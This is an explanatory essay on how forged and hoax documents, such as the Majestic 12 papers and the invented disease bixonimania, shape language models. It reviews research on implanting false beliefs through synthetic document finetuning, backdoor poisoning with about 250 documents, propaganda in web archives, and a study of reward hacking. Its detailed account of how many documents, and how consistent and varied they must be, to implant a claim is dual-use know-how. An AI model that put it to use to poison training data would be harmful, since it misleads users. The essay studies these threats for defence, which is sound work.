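# How language models should weigh forged and apocryphal documents in their training data

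## What forged documents are and how they reach a language model

A language model learns to produce text by predicting, many billions of times over, what comes next in a huge collection of existing text. Most of that collection comes from the web, which contains forgeries, hoaxes presented as leaked papers or scientific reports, and old texts that circulate under the wrong author's name. A model that learns from these documents may repeat their contents years later to someone who has never seen them. Developers therefore have to decide how a model should weigh such material. They are new to this problem, but historians and courts have long had to establish what a document is before asking what it can prove.

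A forgery is a document whose maker passes it off as the work of an author, office or period that did not produce it. A hoax is a fabrication that someone circulates as true. Many forgeries are also hoaxes, but a report of an invented disease by invented doctors is a hoax that doesn't use a real person's name. An apocryphal document is a text whose claimed origin scholars doubt or reject. If a medieval copyist wrongly guessed the author of an unsigned sermon, the sermon is apocryphal under that author's name, even though nobody meant to deceive. Provenance means where a document came from and who has held it since. Here, "believe" describes how a model answers and acts, with no claim about inner experience.

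### Authenticity and truth

A document is authentic if it comes from the author, office and date it bears, whether or not its contents are true. The Majestic 12 papers, a hoax in the form of a government leak, illustrate the difference between authenticity and truth.

On 29 May 1987 three American flying-saucer researchers, William Moore, Stanton Friedman and Jamie Shandera, released papers that appeared to come from senior levels of the US government. According to these papers, President Truman had set up a secret committee of twelve, called MJ-12, in September 1947, after the recovery of a crashed saucer and four alien bodies. *The MJ-12 Crashed-Saucer Documents*, by the aerospace editor Philip Klass (1988), describes how the papers surfaced. By Moore's account, Shandera received a roll of undeveloped film in December 1984, in a plain brown wrapper with no return address. The film showed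 a memo with Truman's signature and a briefing for President-elect Eisenhower dated November 1952. In July 1985 Moore and Shandera found a third paper in the National Archives in Washington. It was a memo dated 14 July 1954, apparently from Eisenhower's assistant Robert Cutler, about an upcoming MJ-12 briefing.

Archivists could examine the Cutler memo directly, and the National Archives' *Project BLUE BOOK*, a reference page on flying-saucer records, lists its faults. Archivists file that series of papers by register number, and the memo has none. The National Security Council began using the memo's secrecy marking only under President Nixon. Cutler was inspecting military bases in Europe and North Africa on the day he supposedly issued it. Klass added objections to the papers on the film. The briefing has dates such as "18 November, 1952", which mix military and civilian styles, and Truman's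 signature, though real, could have been photocopied onto a new text.

Klass's objection to the typeface of the Cutler memo failed. Friedman, who defended the papers for decades, reported in The Black Vault's *Update on Operation Majestic 12 Documents* that Klass had paid him $1,000 for producing more than fourteen documents in the same typeface. Cutler's travels and the Nixon-era marking are much better reasons for doubt than the typeface, and Friedman's documents don't address them.

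The forged papers contain some true statements, so a reader who learns that they are fake should not conclude that everything in them is false. One version mentions Project Grudge, which was a real Air Force project according to *Conspiracy Weary*, MuckRock's reading of the FBI's file on the affair. Authentic documents can also mislead. According to a CIA study that MuckRock quotes, the Air Force itself made "misleading and deceptive statements to the public" to protect secret flights that people had mistaken for alien craft.

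A forgery is also good evidence about its forger. The marking on the Cutler memo dates the forgery to between Nixon's inauguration in 1969 and the summer of 1985. Klass went further and noted that Moore's letters to him had the same odd comma in their dates. This is only a ground for suspicion, since other people may share the habit, and some have suspected the government itself of the forgery.

### Why a leak persuades

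Papers with such faults kept their defenders partly because they arrived as leaks. Readers would normally reject an official letter with no sender, no file copy and no confirmation from the office concerned. But if the letter is presented as a leak, its defenders can explain each gap. They can say that the sender hid because leaking is a crime, that the files hold no copy because the matter was too secret for ordinary files, and that the government denies the letter because governments routinely deny secrets.

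The official denial in this case is genuine. The FBI's *Unexplained Phenomenon*, an index to its released files, records that two of its offices received versions of the briefing in 1988 and that an Air Force investigation found the document to be fake. MuckRock found no sign in the file that the Bureau investigated on its own. The Air Force told the Bureau that the document was "completely bogus", and the Bureau closed the case. Skeptoid, a podcast on popular mysteries, concedes that a government might well call an authentic document bogus once copies were everywhere.

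That concession is correct, and a line of probability theory shows how far it reaches. Evidence changes the odds that a document is genuine as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if genuine) ÷ P(evidence if forged)

If the government would deny a real leak about as surely as a false one, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and the denial hardly changes the odds that the leak is real. A believer who treats the denial as support is therefore mistaken. For an anonymous film about alien bodies, those odds start very low, and they stay very low after the denial. Secrecy also doesn't explain why a document has a marking that officials began to use some fifteen years after the date on the page.

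Being held by a respectable archive also made the papers seem credible. Moore's release described the Cutler memo as carrying an "authenticating stamp from the National Archives". The Archives' certificate attests only that a copy matches a paper in its custody. "We do not authenticate documents or the information contained in a document," the Archives explains on its page. The memo's provenance can be traced back only to a box in 1985.

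### From the web into an answer

The Majestic 12 papers are online as scans and transcripts, along with defences and debunkings of them. They can reach a model's answer by two main routes. The model may have learned from them in training, or software may supply them when a user asks a question.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Programs called crawlers collect web pages, other software strips each page down to plain text, and developers filter the result. This process removes much that a human reader would use. Atlas Obscura's *The FBI Debunked These UFO Documents in the Most Childish Way Possible* recounts how someone at the FBI wrote "bogus" in giant letters across the Bureau's copies of the Majestic 12 papers. Software that extracts only the typed words would keep the forged text without that verdict.

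The text then goes to the model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training penalises it by

loss = −log P(actual next token | the tokens before it)

The higher the probability the model gave the actual token, the smaller the penalty. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty. The formula doesn't include whether the text is true or who wrote it, so a sentence from a forged memo changes the weights by the same rule as a sentence from a real one.

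A model normally keeps no record of which document it learned a claim from, because every document alters many of the same weights and the changes add up, much as a bank balance combines deposits without listing them. A model can still name a source when asked, and the name may be right, but the model predicts it the same way it predicts the rest of the answer, rather than looking it up. Developers can reduce the problem by including the source's name in the training text, so that the model learns to connect the source with the claim.

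After pretraining, developers often finetune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as example answers to users' questions or documents on a specialized subject. Finetuning changes the weights by the same kind of process as pretraining, so a forged document in this smaller set can also affect the model.

Unlike training text, text in the context influences a model's answer without changing its weights. The context is all the text the model is given when it answers, including the user's question, any documents the user pastes in, and the conversation so far. In retrieval, software fetches documents, usually through a web search, and adds them to the context. TidBITS's *AI Answer Engines Are Worth Trying* (2025) describes how the answer engine Perplexity runs a search before writing a reply. Retrieval can pick up new information within minutes. GZERO Media's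 *Perplex Me Not* describes asking Perplexity in 2024 whether Miley Cyrus had won a Grammy, minutes after her first win. The reply was correct and cited news stories too recent for any training run to have absorbed.

When a model retrieves a page, the software can show the page's address and date to the model and the user, and either can examine the source. A claim the model learned in pretraining comes without an address, a date or a source to examine.

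### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, set out to follow one false claim along these routes. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted an example for her students, few of whom understood where language models get their information. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition of sore eyes and pinkish eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Before releasing anything, they consulted physicians and patients about how to limit the harm.

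The name first appeared in blog posts on Medium in March 2024. Two preprints followed on Preprints.org, which posts papers before peer review. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went up on 26 April under the names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It reports a program that detects the disease with 92% accuracy and estimates that about 1 in 90,000 people have the disease. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), went up on 6 May and describes a randomised trial of blue light. By the definitions above, the papers are hoaxes rather than forgeries in the strict sense, because the doctors and their university never existed.

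Osmanovic Thunström filled both preprints with signs of fakery. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser", and the second preprint's title includes the phrase "r-BS design". The first preprint states after its accuracy figure that "this entire paper is made up". The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z on a medical scale that runs from I to VI. Both papers acknowledge funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and the first also acknowledges a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The physics is also wrong, because the "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green, yellow and red.

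Within weeks, chatbots were presenting the disease as real. Chris Stokel-Walker reported this in Nature in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats the chatbots' answers from his article. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted it. According to the careers site Academic Jobs, Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. The first preprint gives the same figure.

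Some of these answers came from questions that already contained the word "bixonimania", and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The hoax therefore came after the ordinary diagnoses rather than replacing them, at a point where there were few competing documents.

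Human readers did no better in at least one case. In November 2024 the medical journal Cureus published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint. Osmanovic Thunström thinks that this support from a peer-reviewed article made models more likely to treat the disease as real, though she did not test the effect separately.

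The journal retracted the article after Nature asked about it. The retraction notice of 30 March 2026 (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*) gives as grounds three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and records that the three dermatologists disagree with the decision. On 10 April 2026, Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania*, and replaced it with a notice citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server also took down the first preprint. Both had been online for almost two years.

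By then chatbots were giving mixed answers. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then presented the disease as real a few days later. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company's technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

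The experiment doesn't show how the hoax got into the answers. Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, but she also mentions that chatbots now read the internet live. The dates make live search the more likely source of the earliest answers. Developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, so a blog post from March 2024 could hardly have shaped the weights of a chatbot that answered in April. If the question contained the invented name, a model may also have made up a plausible disease to match it. The 2026 answers could have come from either training or search. ChatGPT changed its answer within days, which seems more likely to reflect different search results, different wording of the question or the randomness in how models choose words than new training. To separate these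 routes, a researcher would have to put the same questions to the same models with web search switched on and off, and include models whose training data ended before March 2024.

The two routes call for different repairs. If a chatbot found the preprints by searching, withdrawing them fixes the problem once search engines drop their copies. If the claim is in the model's weights, deleting the page doesn't remove it, and developers have to retrain the model or correct it in some other way.

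How harshly to judge a model depends on how much of the paper it received. A system that retrieved the full text had the sentence "this entire paper is made up" in its input and ignored it. But search software often passes on only an extract, and the abstract of the first preprint doesn't disclose that the paper is fake. A model that saw only the abstract made a more forgivable mistake, closer to that of a doctor who cites a paper after skimming its first paragraph.

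### Four views on what to do

Researchers and developers have four broad options for documents like these. They can remove forgeries and hoaxes from the data before training, so that no model learns about bixonimania from the preprints. They can leave the documents in and label them as false, so that a model learns about the hoax as a hoax. They can rely on the model to learn which sources deserve trust from how reliable sources agree with one another and with the rest of its training data. Or they can have the model judge each document as a historian would, first checking who made it, when, and how it came to light (external criticism), and then whether its contents deserve belief (internal criticism).

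## How training on false documents changes what a model asserts

Each of these options rests on an assumption about how much a false document changes a model's answers. Researchers can measure the effect by writing false documents and training a model on them. They have found that a model can come to treat an invented claim much like ordinary knowledge if the claim is not absurd and the model trains on thousands of documents that agree with one another. A few hundred documents usually have little effect.

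### Why predicting text doesn't favour the truth

The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that many documents contain the opening "President Truman set up MJ-12 in". In a fraction q of them the forgers' date follows, and in the rest something else does. If the model gives the forgers' date a probability p, its average penalty is

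average loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q. A model that has learned the opening perfectly therefore gives the forgers' date exactly as often as the documents do. Truth affects the result only if true statements are more common than false ones or easier to predict.

If a name appears only in a hoax, q is close to 1. Before journalists exposed bixonimania, most texts that used the word presumably treated it as a disease, so a model that had learned the word had little basis for predicting anything else.

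True statements may be easier to predict because they agree, while errors scatter in many directions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this gives the truth an advantage. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an error. The measure of preference was

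share = P(correct answer) / [P(correct answer) + sum of P(each possible false answer)]

A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct answer a share of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59%, and smaller models did not favor it. When one wrong rule produced all the errors in each type of problem, the correct answer's share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. It was below 50% mainly because the false answers were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get higher probabilities.

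A consistent wrong rule did not always remove the correct answer's advantage. With a different wrong rule, which corrupted only one step of the solution, the correct answer kept a share of 55.6%. These are also tiny models doing school mathematics. But the experiment is a rare test of falsehoods that appear as often as their corrections, and it suggests that unrelated errors partly cancel out, while consistent ones may not. A forgery that many people retell faithfully is more like a consistent error.

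Distinguishing "this text says so" from "this is so" can help a model predict text. A model predicts each word from everything earlier in the text, and true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A page with two false claims about the moon landings will probably contain a third, so a model that represents the page as unreliable will predict the next claim better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) observed this effect in a one-layer toy model. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps and much later began to represent true and false statements differently, which further reduced its prediction error. Experiments with ordinary pretrained models supported the same account.

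*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed a similar mechanism for authors. Its hypothesis is that truthful authors write like one another, as do untruthful ones, and that a model infers which group a text comes from.

Either mechanism could let a model predict the next line of a forged memo without repeating the memo's contents to a user as fact. But both work only if the false text resembles other false texts. Forgers imitate reliable documents and mix in true statements, as the makers of the Majestic 12 papers did by mentioning the real Project Grudge. This kind of learning is therefore likely to help less with better forgeries.

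### How researchers implant a false claim

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), researchers finetune a model on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Safety researchers use the technique to study how a model behaves when it holds a particular belief, including a false one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well it works, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model that Meta released for anyone to download. Their procedure for each claim had four steps:

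1. They began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It included background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It then thought of specific documents of each type, wrote them in full, and criticised and revised them. The documents averaged about 500 tokens.
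3. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mixed 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They finetuned the chat model on this mixture with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, but left the marker itself out of the penalty.

The marker and the web pages kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

One description is of "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", a supposed tendency of traders to place orders at prices that follow the golden ratio. It credits a Dr Elena Marconi with discovering this in 2018, and cites brain scans by a Stanford neuroscientist and an Oxford institute's analysis of 14 million trades. Like bixonimania, this is a plausible technical term backed by invented research, and the resulting documents would be a hoax if someone posted them online as genuine.

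The researchers implanted 24 claims, one at a time, and sorted them by expected difficulty. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall, and workers built the real one in late 1989 |
| Subtle: a technical falsehood that sounds plausible | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
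| False event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| False event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

They compared SDF with two methods that require less computation. For prompting, they put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. For direct editing, they used an algorithm called AlphaEdit to find the layer where a fact seems to be stored and change its weights so that the model links the fact's subject to a new answer.

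### How deep the implanted belief goes

A model may repeat a sentence from its training without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. For the tests of behaviour, another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the facts, and the researchers discarded unclear answers.

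To test generality, they set tasks that depended on the false claim without stating it. After training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They asked the Fibonacci model to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. It attributed the programmes' growth to the fictitious brain scans and estimated $66 million a year. Both SDF and prompting usually carried the claims into such answers, though less reliably for egregious claims, while direct editing mostly failed. Beliefs from English documents also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

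The researchers challenged the models' belief in the false claim in three ways. They told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but SDF models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. In the Kansas case, the model responded to the warning by repeating the invented result, 52% to 48%, "according to verified information".

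More reasoning didn't help much either. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, rarely changed its position when given up to about 1,200 tokens to question its belief. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger ones believed the claims as firmly as smaller ones, or more firmly, and the GPT-4.1 series showed the same trend. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones, with more training in reasoning, might catch more such errors.

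Whether a model seemed to believe the egregious claims depended more on how the researchers asked about them. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Contrary evidence reduced belief in the implanted claims much more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the real facts. But a detailed false account swayed the original model, which had not been trained on the false documents, about as strongly. The correction seems to have worked because models defer to detailed documents in their context, so they would presumably defer to a well-made forgery there too.

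The internal test used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on ordinary facts, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either SDF or prompting, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

Slocum and colleagues got a different result from a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single smaller model and added 20 claims to the test that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

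The result does not prove that the model still internally represented the claims as false in the other cases. The synthetic documents presented strange claims as discoveries, so they used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference. The results for events after the cutoff are also weak evidence for the power of training, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. Even before training on the synthetic documents, the model often rated the false versions, in which many of the events never happened, as more likely.

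### Which documents implant a belief best

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, belief in the more plausible claims was firm, while belief in the egregious ones kept growing with more documents.

Repeating documents could partly replace adding new ones. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but reused a smaller set of documents, results for the more plausible claims did not get worse. The result for one egregious claim, about a supposed custom among programmers, fell from 80% to 50% when they cut the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000.

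Consistency affected belief more than realism did. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the description of the false world in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained blanks such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model revise them. Belief rose considerably when the revisions made the documents agree with the description or support the claim more directly, and much less when they made the documents look more realistic. The original Llama model rated many of the finished documents as obviously synthetic when asked, but still learned their contents in training. Changing the apparent standing of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference, and warnings attached to the documents weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

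More varied documents produced deeper belief. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. The least varied set only paraphrased the original description. It did about as well as the varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on the indirect tasks. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on a claim in a recipe, a safety manual and a trade report has to connect it with what it has already learned about each subject.

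The best predictor of whether training succeeded was how plausible the claim already was to the model. Before training, the researchers had the model choose between the true and false versions of each claim and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less.

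### The same claim in a prompt

When a false claim appears in the context, a model can still see where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, examined how much this matters. They put a false statement in a labelled slot in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small model, and asked the model related questions. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the statement without naming the instructions as its source.

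By that measure, the original model scored 0.09 on simple questions, where 1 would mean belief in every answer. But in a separate run with 80 false statements, it went along with them in 30% of its answers. In only 8% did it do so without naming the source. In the rest of that 30%, it used wording such as "the provided facts state that", as a careful reader of a doubtful document might.

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into the words that this activity makes more likely. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared well above their usual level when the original model processed an answer based on a false statement in the slot, but not when the model had gone through SDF on the same statement.

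The researchers then trained the model to treat whatever was in the slot as its own knowledge. They finetuned it on documents about many false statements, putting the relevant statement in the slot before each document, and tested it on statements not used in training. Its score rose to 0.65 after training on 100 statements and to 0.86 after 10,000. But when a user pushed back, the trained model gave up false claims more readily than an SDF model did.

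Training can therefore weaken the original model's habit of naming its source. Training in the opposite direction might strengthen the habit, but Sutradhar and Roger did not try that. In a further stage, they penalised the model for mentioning the slot, and its score rose again. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned not to mention the source. The new statements also came from the same generator as the training statements, so the method may work less well on other kinds of claim.

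Unlike prompting, SDF made models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or the made-up Ondari River, after training on 10,000 documents about one false claim. The model that took its claims from the slot kept most of this ability. Heavy training on one falsehood may therefore harm a model's judgment of matters the documents don't cover.

The contrast between context and training has exceptions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini rarely gave up this identity under ordinary questioning. With less plausible scenarios, it almost always returned to its real identity when they told it to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues suspect that how firmly a belief survives a change of context depends mostly on its content,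 regardless of whether it came from a prompt or from finetuning.

The wording of the prompts may explain an apparent conflict between the studies. Slocum and colleagues used the most persuasive of 20 elaborate prompts, and the ordinary probe classified the prompted claims as true. The lens of Sutradhar and Roger showed signs of disbelief when they inserted a bare statement. The studies also used different models and instruments, so wording may be only part of the reason.

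### What the tests of belief can miss

A model can pass tests of how deeply it believes a claim and still not learn from later experience as if the claim were true. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found this with a claim about reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by a trick instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that shuts itself down before the tests run. Earlier research had shown that models that learn such tricks often begin to misbehave in other ways, but much less if their instructions during training describe the tricks as acceptable.

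Jose and Stastny tried to provide the same protection with documents. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. But when they then trained it to reward hack, it misbehaved more widely than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. An instruction in the prompt did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

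The documents worked as intended when they linked reward hacking to ethical opinions that the model had not previously associated with it. After learning to hack, the model adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF is better at adding a new association than at overriding an old one.

Their claim was about what is acceptable, so it applies to historical forgeries only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a hoax about a new disease can add a belief where the model had none. A forgery that contradicts well-documented history may change what the model says but leave much of what it learned earlier intact.

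### From finetuning to a forgery on the web

None of these experiments reproduces how a model is exposed to forgeries in pretraining. The 40,000 documents for each claim contained about 20 million tokens and made up half of the documents in the finetuning set. In a pretraining corpus of ten trillion tokens, they would account for two of every million tokens. The finetuning also came at the end of training, so no later text could correct the claim. The synthetic documents contained no arguments against the claim, whereas a real forgery often circulates alongside refutations.

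When Slocum and colleagues trained models on the synthetic documents alone, the models mentioned the implanted subject even in answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained to believe a false story about the drug Relyvrio brought it up when a user asked about careers in health policy. Adding web pages to the training data made this less common. In a test on a small model with 8,000 synthetic documents, extra web text weakened the traces of the claim in the model's internal activity but left the belief in place. A model can therefore still believe a false claim after some dilution, though none of these studies diluted the documents as much as pretraining would.

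The range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is therefore not a threshold for the web. The number needed could be higher where refutations compete with a claim, and lower where the claim concerns a name that appears nowhere else. The findings about consistency, variety and plausibility are more likely to apply there, because they concern how claims fit with each other and with what the model already knows.

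If the SDF results do carry over, a forgery's retellings matter more than the forgery itself. The Majestic 12 papers, released in 1987, are a few short documents that would make up a tiny amount of training text on their own, but believers have retold them in books, articles, interviews and forum posts. When these accounts agree on the secret committee, its twelve members and the date in September 1947, they resemble an unplanned set of SDF documents. A model could learn the story from them without training on the forged pages, and even careless or badly written retellings would still have an effect. Retellings that contradict one another should have less influence.

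A model would probably absorb some parts of the story more readily than others. The claim that alien bodies were recovered conflicts with much of what a model has learned, so a model might repeat it in answer to a leading question but reject it when asked to check the account. The claims that Truman created a secret advisory committee in 1947 and that Robert Cutler wrote a memo about one of its briefings are much more ordinary. A model could absorb these details while rejecting the aliens, then repeat them in an answer about Cold War government, where a user would have little reason to suspect a flying-saucer hoax.

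Bixonimania appeared in two preprints, some blog posts and a few citations, far fewer documents than the thousands used in the experiments. This is another reason to think that chatbots first found the disease through live search. The invented name could still have made the hoax easier to learn than an ordinary false claim, because almost no other text defined the word.

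## The view that forged documents should be removed from training data

If a few thousand documents that agree with one another can implant a false claim, the most direct defence is to delete them before training starts. Once someone has identified a false document, deleting it from a corpus is easy. Removing its effects from a trained model is much harder, because the same weights also store everything else the model has learned. Retraining from scratch takes a lot of computing even for a modest model. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Latvian company Tilde used about 1.5 million GPU hours to train a model with 30 billion weights.

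### Repairing a finished model

Developers can try to repair a model with less compute by training it a little more on better text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this by training existing models on statements that gave false capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on the same text with the true capitals. They then asked the models direct questions and had them play a game.

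The game uses a fixed rule to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The model answers the rule's seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities, and the rule picks the card that best fits the answers. Because the rule never changes, the pick can change only if the answers do.

Further training on text that didn't mention the countries concerned failed to remove the false capitals. In one set of runs, the models began their answers with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before this training and on 146 after it. Training on the true statements worked much better on direct questions, and the models then preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time. But in the game, these corrected models found the right card only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same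 training. The models that had seen them rarely applied the rule to the false capital, and their yes-or-no answers had become close to random.

This result comes from one model and three runs, in which the false statements had replaced the true ones. When Tian and Rizoiu put the false statements beside the true ones, as usually happens on the web, the corrected models still found the right card 82.7% of the time and did not do consistently worse than models that had never been trained on the false statements. Repair may be fairly easy for a well-documented fact and much harder for a false claim that nothing in the training data contradicted.

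### Propaganda in a public web archive

Removal is only worthwhile if false documents reach the training data. DFRLab, the digital forensics laboratory of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, published *Pravda in the pipeline* in April 2026. The lab searched Common Crawl, the public web archive, for material from several Russian and Chinese operations, including the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. By one count that Bergmanis and colleagues cite, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers.

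The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release of Common Crawl. The network makes its pages easy to collect by publishing a sitemap, which lists the address of each page for crawlers.

Developers filter the archive before using it, so a page in it may never reach a model. DFRLab therefore tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that hasn't been trained to act as a chatbot. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the article's words. It couldn't test the Pravda pages this way, because the model's training text ends in December 2023 and most of the pages are newer.

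DFRLab tested the model with a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the site's content.

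Web design also affected what reached the model. The websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, use a script to load their articles. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the script, so the archive holds empty pages. The press releases on the same sites are in plain text, and the model reproduced one of them, about a Chinese television documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word.

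The RT test shows that at least one copy of a false article got past Meta's filters. It doesn't show that the model would tell a user the story is true, because a model can recite a text and still label it false when asked about it. The model's failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's pages is weak evidence that Meta excluded them, because models tend to recite passages they have seen many times and can learn a claim without memorising anyone's wording.

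The RT article is authentic, because RT published it under its own name, but its contents are false. A filter that removes only forgeries would keep it. To remove it, developers would have to judge its claims or distrust everything RT publishes.

### How few documents are enough

DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to "compromise the answers" of a large model. That experiment tested the narrower question of whether planted documents could create a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when a trigger does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The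 model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

To test the backdoor, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured how much less predictable the model's continuation became. The attack failed with 100 planted documents. With 250, every model produced gibberish, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

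None of these models acquired a false belief. No other text shows a model what should follow an invented trigger phrase, so nothing in the corpus contradicts the planted documents, however large it grows. A false claim about a real subject has to compete with everything else written about that subject. Souly and colleagues also found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

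When training data contains both true and false versions of a fact, their proportions seem to matter. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes further training of existing models on mixtures of the two. When 10% of the versions were false, 8% of the final answers were false, 64% were correct and the rest were ambiguous. When 90% were false, the models came to favour the false version for most questions.

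An earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), reports that planted text making up 0.1% of the pretraining data could shift a model's beliefs, and that the shift survived the training that turned the model into a chatbot. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 0.1% would be ten billion tokens, far more than any single forgery could supply.

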